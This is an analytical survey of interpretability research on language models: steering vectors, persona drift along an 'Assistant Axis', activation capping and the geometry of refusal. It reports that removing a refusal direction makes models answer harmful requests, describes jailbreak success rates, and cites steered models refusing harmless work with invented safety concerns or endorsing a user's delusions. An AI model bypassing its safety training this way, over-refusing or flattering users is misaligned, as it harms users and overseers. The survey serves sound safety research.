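In the formula, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides a way to test this. Gemma-3-27B chose between pairs of tasks as the default Assistant, and the researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations how strongly the model favoured each task. They then used the probe's weights as a steering direction while the model enacted other personas.

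In open-ended conversation, a modest amount of steering raised a judge's evilness score from 3.14 to 4.9 when the prompt described a sadistic character. With the Assistant persona, the score stayed near 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Steering in one direction still made the Assistant refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify this, while steering in the other direction made it refuse work as beneath it.

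Taken alone, the evilness scores are consistent with a constant shift. Suppose steering adds 5 to the log odds of an evil reply. A persona that starts at 0 goes from 50% to 99% evil replies, while an Assistant that starts at −15 reaches −10, which is still less than one evil reply in 20,000. The task choices described in the previous section are harder to explain with a constant shift, because the effect of steering levelled off at a different point for each persona, and neither point was close to the bottom of the scale.

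The probe's readings suggest why the persona makes a difference. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. A comparison probe, trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, showed no such reversal, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain it. The probe's direction seems to represent what the current character favours, so the same push on the activations can change behaviour differently for a sadist and for an assistant.

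The average score of 3.14 may partly reflect a mixture of refusals and thoroughly evil replies. In one published example, the experimenters asked the evil persona what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it refused to play the role and spoke of empathy and growth. With steering, it described betrayal and screams with relish. If the average does reflect such a mixture, steering mainly raised the share of evil replies and made each one only slightly more evil, if at all.

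Two results count against the explanation that the direction simply makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, against its instructions, and it also changed the Assistant, which had no persona prompt. But the effect may be specific to certain models. In a small pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved the choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) likewise describes concepts that are present in the activations but have no effect when steered, because their directions do not line up with the model's output.

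Even when the persona stays the same, steering affects different inputs differently. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that the standard steering vector moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They trace this to a small component of the vector, 1% to 5% of its squared length, to which the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive. Steering along that component alone reversed the intended effect for 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) relates the problem to how vectors are made, since an average direction works poorly when the individual differences behind it point in different directions.

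All of this is consistent with a good fit to averages. For example, if steering adds 3 to the log odds on two thirds of inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest, the mean shift is constant at about 1.7.

Fine-tuning also shifts behaviour unevenly across subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. On the probit scale, which stretches the extremes much as log odds do, the rates for the trained subject and another subject fell roughly on a straight line, as they should if both depend on one graded quantity. If training shifted both subjects equally, the slope would be 1. After training on extreme sports, the slope for medical advice was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four models and 0.16 in the fifth. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1.

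### Adding trait vectors

If traits are directions, adding two of them should produce a character with both. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested this with ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology. A judge model scored the steered answers of Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 100 for each trait:

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
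| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

With both vectors, the model was almost as inventive as with the first alone and almost as nervous as with the second alone. Even the side effect on carelessness was additive (2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2). This sum is on the judge's scale, but the formula above predicts addition in log odds, which would give 12.9 if the scores are treated as probabilities. Similar scores in the study have margins of error of 1 to 1.6 points, so it is hard to tell from this example which kind of addition occurred.

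In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied the "compassionate" one. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1.

If the judge scored the same answers for both traits, some single answers in the bottom row of the table must combine inventiveness and nervousness, because the lower of an answer's two scores must average at least 87.9 + 44.8 − 100 = 32.7. The answers therefore can't divide neatly into inventive ones and nervous ones. Nervousness could still be all or nothing, with some inventive answers very nervous and others calm.

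A published example shows a blend more directly. The model plays the overworked owner of a food truck who has been invited to join a local association. In the steered reply, the owner grumbles about a broken generator and the health inspector, admits that the marketing could help, and promises to think about it. Stress and courtesy appear together within a few sentences. This is a single case that the researchers picked to illustrate their method.

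Feng and colleagues call their vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles, but some pairs are far from orthogonal. The cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. They attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. Such overlaps limit how well adding vectors can combine traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model can express two traits together when their directions are at right angles, and that subtracting one trait gets harder as the directions align.

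*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a broader survey, found addition much less dependable. It tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits at the highest steering strength it used. The traits combined in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the traits interfered destructively in 40. All 40 were pairs of traits that the model does not show naturally but that steering can bring out. When the model naturally showed one of the two traits, the worst outcome was that the other disappeared.

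Geometry explains some of this dominance. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that trait vectors differ in length, so a long one can swamp a short one, and that the angles between them vary. The directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45. If both vectors have length 1, the projection of their sum onto each is only 0.55, so each trait gets about half the intended push. For "casual" and "empathetic", with a cosine of 0.46, each gets almost one and a half times the intended push. One trait can therefore take over completely even when the two vectors are simply added, so such dominance is weak evidence for separate modes.

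### Which behaviours respond to steering

The same strength of steering affects some traits much more than others. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one unit raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, but two units raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Dependability and calm began above 90, so they had almost no room to rise. The researchers attribute the resistance of self-interest to safety training. This is doubtful as a general rule, because steering Llama-3-8B with the corresponding vector produced a score of 4.75 out of 5 in their tests with a different set of questions.

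The effect of steering can depend as much on the layer as on the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, one unit of steering gave a carelessness score of 84.4 at layer 20, compared with 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that steering a larger Qwen model produced the most unsafe advice at a middle layer, and far less at early or late layers.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made the widest comparison, with 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared steering with a plain instruction to adopt the behaviour, and had GPT-4.1 score how well each answer showed it:

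| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. A vector might make the model sound like a physicist without making it draw on Curie's biography, whereas a prompt with Curie's name does both. If so, some personas would be too complex for a single direction to capture, even if each of their traits has its own direction.

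The ranking is less secure. When the same study varied steering strength, stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, reversing the order in the table. The experimenters also steered every behaviour at layer 15, which may have suited some better than others. They found no way to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector was unrelated to how well it worked (*r* = −0.05).

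For most behaviours, the trait score rose with gentle steering and then fell as steering grew stronger, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. According to the theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, one reason the trait score falls is that under very strong steering, even most of the target concept's own words become less likely, until a few extreme ones have nearly all the probability. The strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context, so the best setting for one prompt may be too strong for another.

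Some responses to steering are not smooth. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an agent. Autonomy and deference increased with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed. Steering for persistence and risk calibration never increased either trait and only suppressed the agent's habit of asking the user. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse, and higher doses pushed the agent through a stretch of unstable formatting into a new, stable way of behaving. This counts as a switch by the definition used here, since nothing stable lay in between. But it took strong steering, and the agent may never reach such activations on its own.

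## Drift away from the Assistant persona in conversation

Ordinary conversation can move a chat model away from the Assistant persona without any steering. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this persona drift in *The Assistant Axis* and tracked it inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### A map of 275 roles

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues first mapped the characters a model can play. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each. Under these prompts, each model gave 1,200 responses per role to a shared list of 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model classified each response as fully in the role, partly in it (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of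 the role's traits) or not in it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the response tokens to get one vector for the fully in-role responses and another for the partly in-role ones. They computed a vector only if there were at least ten responses of that kind.

The next step was principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These components describe how characters differ, which is only part of what activations contain. On ordinary chat responses, they accounted for 19% to 34% of the total variance.

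The first component is nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. Of the first ten components, this is the only one on which the default Assistant is near an extreme. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from it on the next nine.

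Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis much like the persona vectors described earlier:

**v** = (mean activations of the default Assistant) − (mean of all fully role-playing vectors)

A high projection on the axis **v** means the model is acting like the Assistant. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. In Gemma, the components are almost the same when the base model processes the same responses (0.93 for the first), so much of this structure seems to come from pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict.

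A space with few dimensions could still contain separate modes, because PCA and subtracting averages both find directions whether the data form clusters or a continuous spread. The analysis also reduces each role to a single average.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had a second language model play the user in conversations across four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, based on five user backstories with 20 topics each. The model under study had no system prompt.

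The projection drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. It fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models, regardless of which of three models played the user.

These results are averages and, as with the sycophantic conversations, could hide sudden drops. In the published case studies, the drift looks more gradual. In one, a user becomes convinced that Qwen is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but as the user keeps pushing back, the projection falls over several turns, until Qwen tells the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". But Lu and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate drift, and each point averages all the tokens in a response.

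The finding that coding causes little drift may not hold for long sessions with coding agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied 57 real sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language is. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. Of 23 models compared on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

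This drop often appeared at the first point measured and then persisted without growing steadily. It is also milder than the changes in the therapy-like conversations, since naming Python as a favourite instead of disclaiming preferences already counts as drift. Excerpts from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were reacting more to the kind of text in the context than to a particular history.

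### The latest message and the history behind it

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The latest message predicted this position well, with an R² (the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² = 0.10).

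Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models close to the Assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away. Danilov and colleagues also found that, in Gemma-3-4B, a feature linked to immersive role-play was active in 4.3% of the default Assistant's samples overall, but in up to 23% when the user expressed stress.

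The high R² for position is evidence against strongly self-sustaining states. If a model that had left the Assistant persona tended to stay away from it whatever the user said, the same message would lead to different positions depending on the model's current state, so the message alone would predict position poorly.

One case study gives similar evidence. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the projection started far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, the projection was in the Assistant's range again, and Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an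 "Assistant attractor", a state to which the model tends to return, but Qwen could equally have been responding to whatever it was last asked.

The regression cannot settle the question, because a user's message also reflects the conversation so far. Two hypothetical models show how serious this problem is.

The first model has no memory. Its position depends on the latest message, which accounts for 64% of the variance, and the rest is noise. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so suppose their effects have a correlation ρ of 0.55. The R² for the change in position is then

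R²(change) = R²(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − ρR²)] = 0.64 × 0.45² / [2 × (1 − 0.352)] = 0.10

The second model has two persistent states, Assistant and non-Assistant, and spends half its time in each. At every turn it has a 10% chance of changing state, whatever the user writes. The user reacts to the model, however, so each message reveals the model's state one turn earlier. That state has a correlation of 0.8 with the current one, which gives an R² of 0.64 for position. The message is little help in predicting whether the model is about to change state, and the R² for the change is again 0.10.

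A model with no lasting state and a model that never responds to the user can therefore produce the same two figures, both of which are consistent with the results of Lu and colleagues. To distinguish the two models, an experimenter would have to send the same message after different conversation histories, or test for hysteresis by leading the model away from the Assistant persona and back.

*Where is the Mind?* reports a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious. While generating text, a model stores information about every earlier token, which later tokens can draw on. The experimenters shifted the stored information for Qwen's own earlier replies towards the Assistant persona, without changing the text. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without this change, and a language model in all ten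 trials with it. On 12 further questions, the change lowered a judge's score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

So the persona depends on more than the latest message, but Qwen does not seem to maintain it continuously. When the experimenters held the activations near the Assistant only while Qwen was writing, its activations while reading the user's messages barely changed. Qwen may rebuild the persona for each reply, partly from stored traces of earlier replies. This evidence comes from a single conversation, and it does not show whether the persona would persist after a message that encouraged a different one.

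*Old Habits Die Hard* measures how much refusal, sycophancy and false answers persist from one turn to the next. It adds the probability that a behaviour present in one turn recurs in the next to the probability that an absent one stays absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the behaviour never changes. The average was 1.31 and the highest 1.59, compared with 1.8 for the invented two-state model. These figures may overstate the effect of the previous turn, because the experimenters placed similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to get similar answers anyway. Persistence weakened when they shuffled the topics.

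Ding and colleagues found the usual assistant manner easy to restore in the coding sessions. They inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. This worked in nearly all the models they tested, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the stretch they measured. Placebo exchanges suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. If the models had been in a strongly self-sustaining state, the assistant manner should have been harder to restore.

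### Graded positions and distinct characters

Positions on the Assistant Axis are continuous and correlate somewhat with later behaviour. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening response was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with them (*r* = 0.39 to 0.52).

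A correlation of this size means position on the axis accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in compliance. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, whether they did depended on the character. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but gives little information about which character it has moved towards.

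Steering along the axis gave results that look more like separate modes. Lu and colleagues assigned models roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger or economist, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen usually said it was a language model. When steered away from the Assistant in the debugger role, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a human with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it became C-17, a character who prayed to "the god of the code". Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose.

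These are different kinds of character, and a debugger with a human biography is not an intermediate stage between the Assistant and a mystic. But the judge had to put each response into one category, so the results may look more discrete than they are. The share of non-Assistant characters grew with steering strength, as it would in a mixture whose weights change.

Blends also occur. When asked to be a judge, the unsteered Gemma introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI emulating the role, and said it would be impartial but had no authority to give legal advice. Such partial role-play was common enough to affect the map. The 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model, so in each model about a hundred roles or more had both full and partial role-play responses, with at least ten of each.

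*Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona space contains "basins of attraction", regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. It names three candidates: the Assistant, an evil persona and the persona that claims to be conscious. Its evidence for the Assistant basin is that models leave it only under conversational pressure. This evidence is weak, because a model without basins, whose position followed the user's messages, would also stay put until the messages changed.

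Conversations between copies of the same model provide better evidence for attractors. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had such copies debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. Each model's final messages settled in a characteristic region of text-embedding space, and the conversations reached similar regions when they repeated selected debates with new random seeds or removed the assigned sides. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, though not equally.

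Ko and Geiping's measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages. They take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the numerator includes that spread, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identically distributed messages would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The regions also distinguish one model from another, whereas separate modes would require several regions within a single model.

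Ko and Geiping also cite an observation by Anthropic that fits well with the idea of an attractor. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. With no human to change the subject, each copy may have amplified the other's tone.

### Activation capping

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the projection. With the axis **v** scaled to length 1, activation capping replaces the activations **h** at a layer with

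**h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of **v** to raise it to τ. For example, let **v** = (0.6, 0.8), **h** = (2, 3) and τ = 5. The projection is 3.6, so the cap adds 1.4**v**, which gives (2.84, 4.12) and a projection of exactly 5. All movement at right angles to the axis is preserved.

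Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's average projection and simultaneously capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked for a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. (Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in a summary for general readers.) Capping did not reduce performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and the capped Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress that it had missed.

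This shows that position on the axis at least partly causes the harmful behaviour, since the user's words were the same with and without the cap. The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test. A floor at the Assistant's average also adjusts some ordinary Assistant activations, so the benefit may not come only from undoing drift.

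Capping works equally well whether the model would have slid gradually or jumped, because it blocks the low positions either way. A more informative experiment would remove the cap partway through a conversation. If the projection fell at once to where it would have been without the cap, the drift would come from the text. If the projection stayed high for a while, the model would be carrying some state of its own.

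Capping also left many harmful responses in place. Without it, the jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. Some harmful characters must therefore be compatible with a high position on the axis, or depend on something that a linear direction does not capture. Lu and colleagues doubt that the Assistant corresponds to a single linear direction.

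### Do personas share activations?

If personas were separate states, they might use separate parts of the network. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, tested this with statements written from the viewpoint of 14 personas, such as a utilitarian, a political conservative and an extravert. Three models read the statements, and the activations for statements that fit a persona differed most from those that did not in the last third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama3-8B, Cintas and colleagues then searched for the entries in the activation list, out of 4,096, that best marked each persona:

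| Personas | Entries shared by the whole group | Entries unique to each persona |
|---|---|---|
| Five ethical theories | 17.6% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Four political views | 9.4% | 2.1% to 5.5% |
| Big Five personality traits | 7.6% | 1.5% to 5.1% |

Political views thus look more distinct than ethical theories. But two views can share entries without blending. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two entries and are still at right angles. The clear separation between fitting and non-fitting statements is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Cintas and colleagues kept only statements with confident labels, which removes many borderline cases. The models were also reading about personas rather than enacting them, and the two may not use the same activations.

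Danilov and colleagues studied enacted roles and also found that personas diverge in later layers. Of the features they selected, the Assistant and all four roles shared 24 at an early layer but nine at a late one. The immersive role-play feature that responded to stress was active in at least 97.5% of samples for three roles, but in 45% for an English teacher, the role most similar to the Assistant. A role can therefore be partly immersive across many responses, even if the feature is either on or off in each one.

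*Persona Cartography* (2026) treats personas as positions in a space of traits and moves a model between them by fine-tuning. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of weight changes that can be added to a model, to amplify or suppress each of the Big Five traits. Scaling an adapter changed the strength of its trait, and reversing its sign reversed the effect. When they combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same on those two traits as it did with the matching adapter alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Even a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, altered the model's behaviour.

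These adapters can be adjusted by degrees, which fits graded traits better than a fixed set of characters. The researchers also looked for traits specific to language models by giving a questionnaire of 72 two-way choices after each of 2,500 conversations. A factor analysis produced four dimensions: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. But factor analysis, like PCA, would have produced dimensions even if the conversations had fallen into a few distinct types.

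In a test of drift over 15 turns, the same researchers tried to lower Llama's openness with a system prompt, activation capping or an adapter, running 20 conversations per condition. The system prompt lowered the openness score at first, but the score drifted back to its usual level. Capping and the adapter both kept it low throughout. A system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text as a conversation grows, while a cap or an adapter acts on every token.

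## Refusal

Refusal looks much more like a switch than persona drift does. When a user requests something harmful, a chat model usually either provides it or declines. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had a judge model label the responses. The models did not deliver what the user asked for in 77% of cases, delivered all of it in 17% and delivered part of it in only 4%. In the other 2%, a safety filter seems to have blocked the request. Nine in ten refusals stated outright that the model would not do the task, and the judge labelled none as hedged.

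These figures understate how many responses fall between full compliance and bare refusal. Li and colleagues classify a response by whether it carries out the request, so their non-compliant category includes both bare refusals and responses that decline but then give substantial safer help. The second kind made up about 39% of non-compliant responses, or 30% of all responses. These responses do not necessarily blend two modes, since safer help is one of the behaviours that tend to come with refusal.

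### Scoring partial answers

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the model explains how locks work without giving any usable steps. The binary rule in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts partial fulfilment as compliance. The rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count an on-topic answer without the usable details as a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a separate category, partial compliance, for general information like this, but groups it with refusals in its user study. If a model's answers became gradually vaguer, the point where they would appear to switch from complying to refusing would therefore depend on the rule.

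A third label solves only part of the problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses "partial refusal" for any combination of refusing and complying, including a response that calls an activity unsafe and then explains how to do it. That response contradicts itself, which is different from being mildly helpful throughout. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) instead scores separately how far a response legitimises harm and how far it enables harm. A clear refusal gets 0 on both. A response that condemns a crime and then gives instructions for it can score low on legitimising harm and high on enabling it, whereas a single scale might place it in the middle.

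Some answers are hard to score under any rule. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a small Llama model that agreed to write a program for hacking a bank and produced a script that did little more than print messages. The model complied in form but gave the user nothing harmful. The study's two judge models agreed on 84% of answers.

### Repeated samples of one request

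If a borderline request produces a mixture, the same model should sometimes refuse it and sometimes comply. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply".

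A request counts as having changed label if even one of its 20 answers gets a different label from the rest. Between 5% and 12% of requests did so even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Larsen attributes those changes to rounding differences in the hardware and to errors by the judge. By a stricter criterion, under which a request is unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agree, the share was 7% to 12%.

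Requests for copyrighted text wavered most. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of them were unstable by the stricter criterion, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen gives three examples of unstable requests to this model:

| Request | Refuse | Partial | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| A copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 |

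The middle column contains 27 of the 60 answers, but it would be empty if the model had only mixed full refusals with full compliance. Across all requests, Llama gave partial answers (11%) almost twice as often as it complied fully (6%), whereas Li and colleagues found full compliance much more common. The definitions may explain some of the difference. Larsen defines a partial answer as one that gives limited information with caveats or warnings, while Li and colleagues require it to contain a recognisable part of what the user asked for. The two studies also used different requests and mostly different models.

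Commercial models also refuse inconsistently. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine of them 60 questions, ten times each. Each question asked for a negative opinion about one member of a class of real institutions. Compliance ranged from 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.8% for GPT-5.6 sol. These are averages over questions, so they do not show how often a model gave mixed answers to the same question.

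A separate screen by Jordan addresses this more directly. It took about 4,500 refusals by six models to prompts from public benchmarks and put each prompt to the same model four more times. A later experiment used 399 of these cases in which the model refused on some attempts but not others. Most refusals were therefore fairly stable, but four samples often miss inconsistency. A model with a 10% chance of not refusing each time will still refuse all four times in 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

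The clearest evidence of a mixture comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. An automatic evaluator scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

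In every model, the scores for some prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.5, the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. About half the answers to these prompts therefore scored near 0 and half near 1, with almost none in between. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because any answer the evaluator considers a refusal gets 0. When Yamaguchi and colleagues looked only at answers that followed the same chain of thought, the standard deviation for these prompts was close to 0. The randomness was therefore in the chain of thought, and each chain almost always led to one outcome.

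### A single refusal direction

The idea that refusal is a switch inside the network owes much to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction. Chat models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests when this direction was removed from their activations, and refused harmless requests when it was added. The researchers concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

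Refusal can depend on a single direction without the model having two distinct states. Removing the direction or adding a lot of it shows only what happens at the extremes. As with persona vectors, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a direction whether or not there is a gap between the groups, and clear-cut requests leave out the borderline cases that would show whether there is one. Winninger found that probes on Qwen 3 8B separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy on a narrow, mostly English dataset, but did much worse on a more varied dataset in four languages.

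The refusal direction is also distinct from the Assistant Axis. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities between the two of −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model, so they are almost at right angles. Steering towards a compliant persona weakened refusal, although that persona's direction had cosine similarities of only −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal direction. This overlap is too small for the persona to be simply cancelling the refusal direction, so it probably changes an earlier computation that refusal depends on.

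### Refusal cones

In February 2025, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that many directions can control refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions with the desired effects. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. Given basis directions **b**₁ to **b**ₙ at right angles to each other, the cone is the set of all combinations

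**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

In a plane with basis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter. It contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4), because a negative weight would push against refusal.

Every direction in a refusal cone must meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction must steadily raise the probability that the model refuses, which is a graded effect rather than a switch. Removing it must make the model answer harmful requests that it previously refused, without changing how it handles harmless ones.

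Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and the decline came sooner in smaller models, so five is not a sharp limit.

Directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, activations in later layers also changed along a second direction at right angles to it, because each layer transforms activations nonlinearly. They therefore defined a stricter test, under which removing either of two directions must not change how strongly the other is present at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately passed this test, and removing them together had more effect than removing one.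 The researchers take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. But they trained all the directions to reproduce the same example texts, which they had generated with the earlier averaging method, so the search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had a similarity of at least 0.95, so the differences between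 kinds were not sampling noise.

Steering along the different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In Gemma, each direction made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, since the directions' effects cannot differ much when the model refuses almost everything. At lower strengths the two refusal rates still rose together, although somewhat more slowly for the kinds of refusal unrelated to safety. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near their starting level of 50%.

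A shared component would explain how different directions can have similar effects. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and an individual part, and the individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. If the directions have length 1 and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, the common part has length √0.5, or about 0.71. A push along any of the directions moves the activations about 71% as far along the common part as an equal push directly along it would. If the common part determines whether the model refuses, every direction works about equally well.

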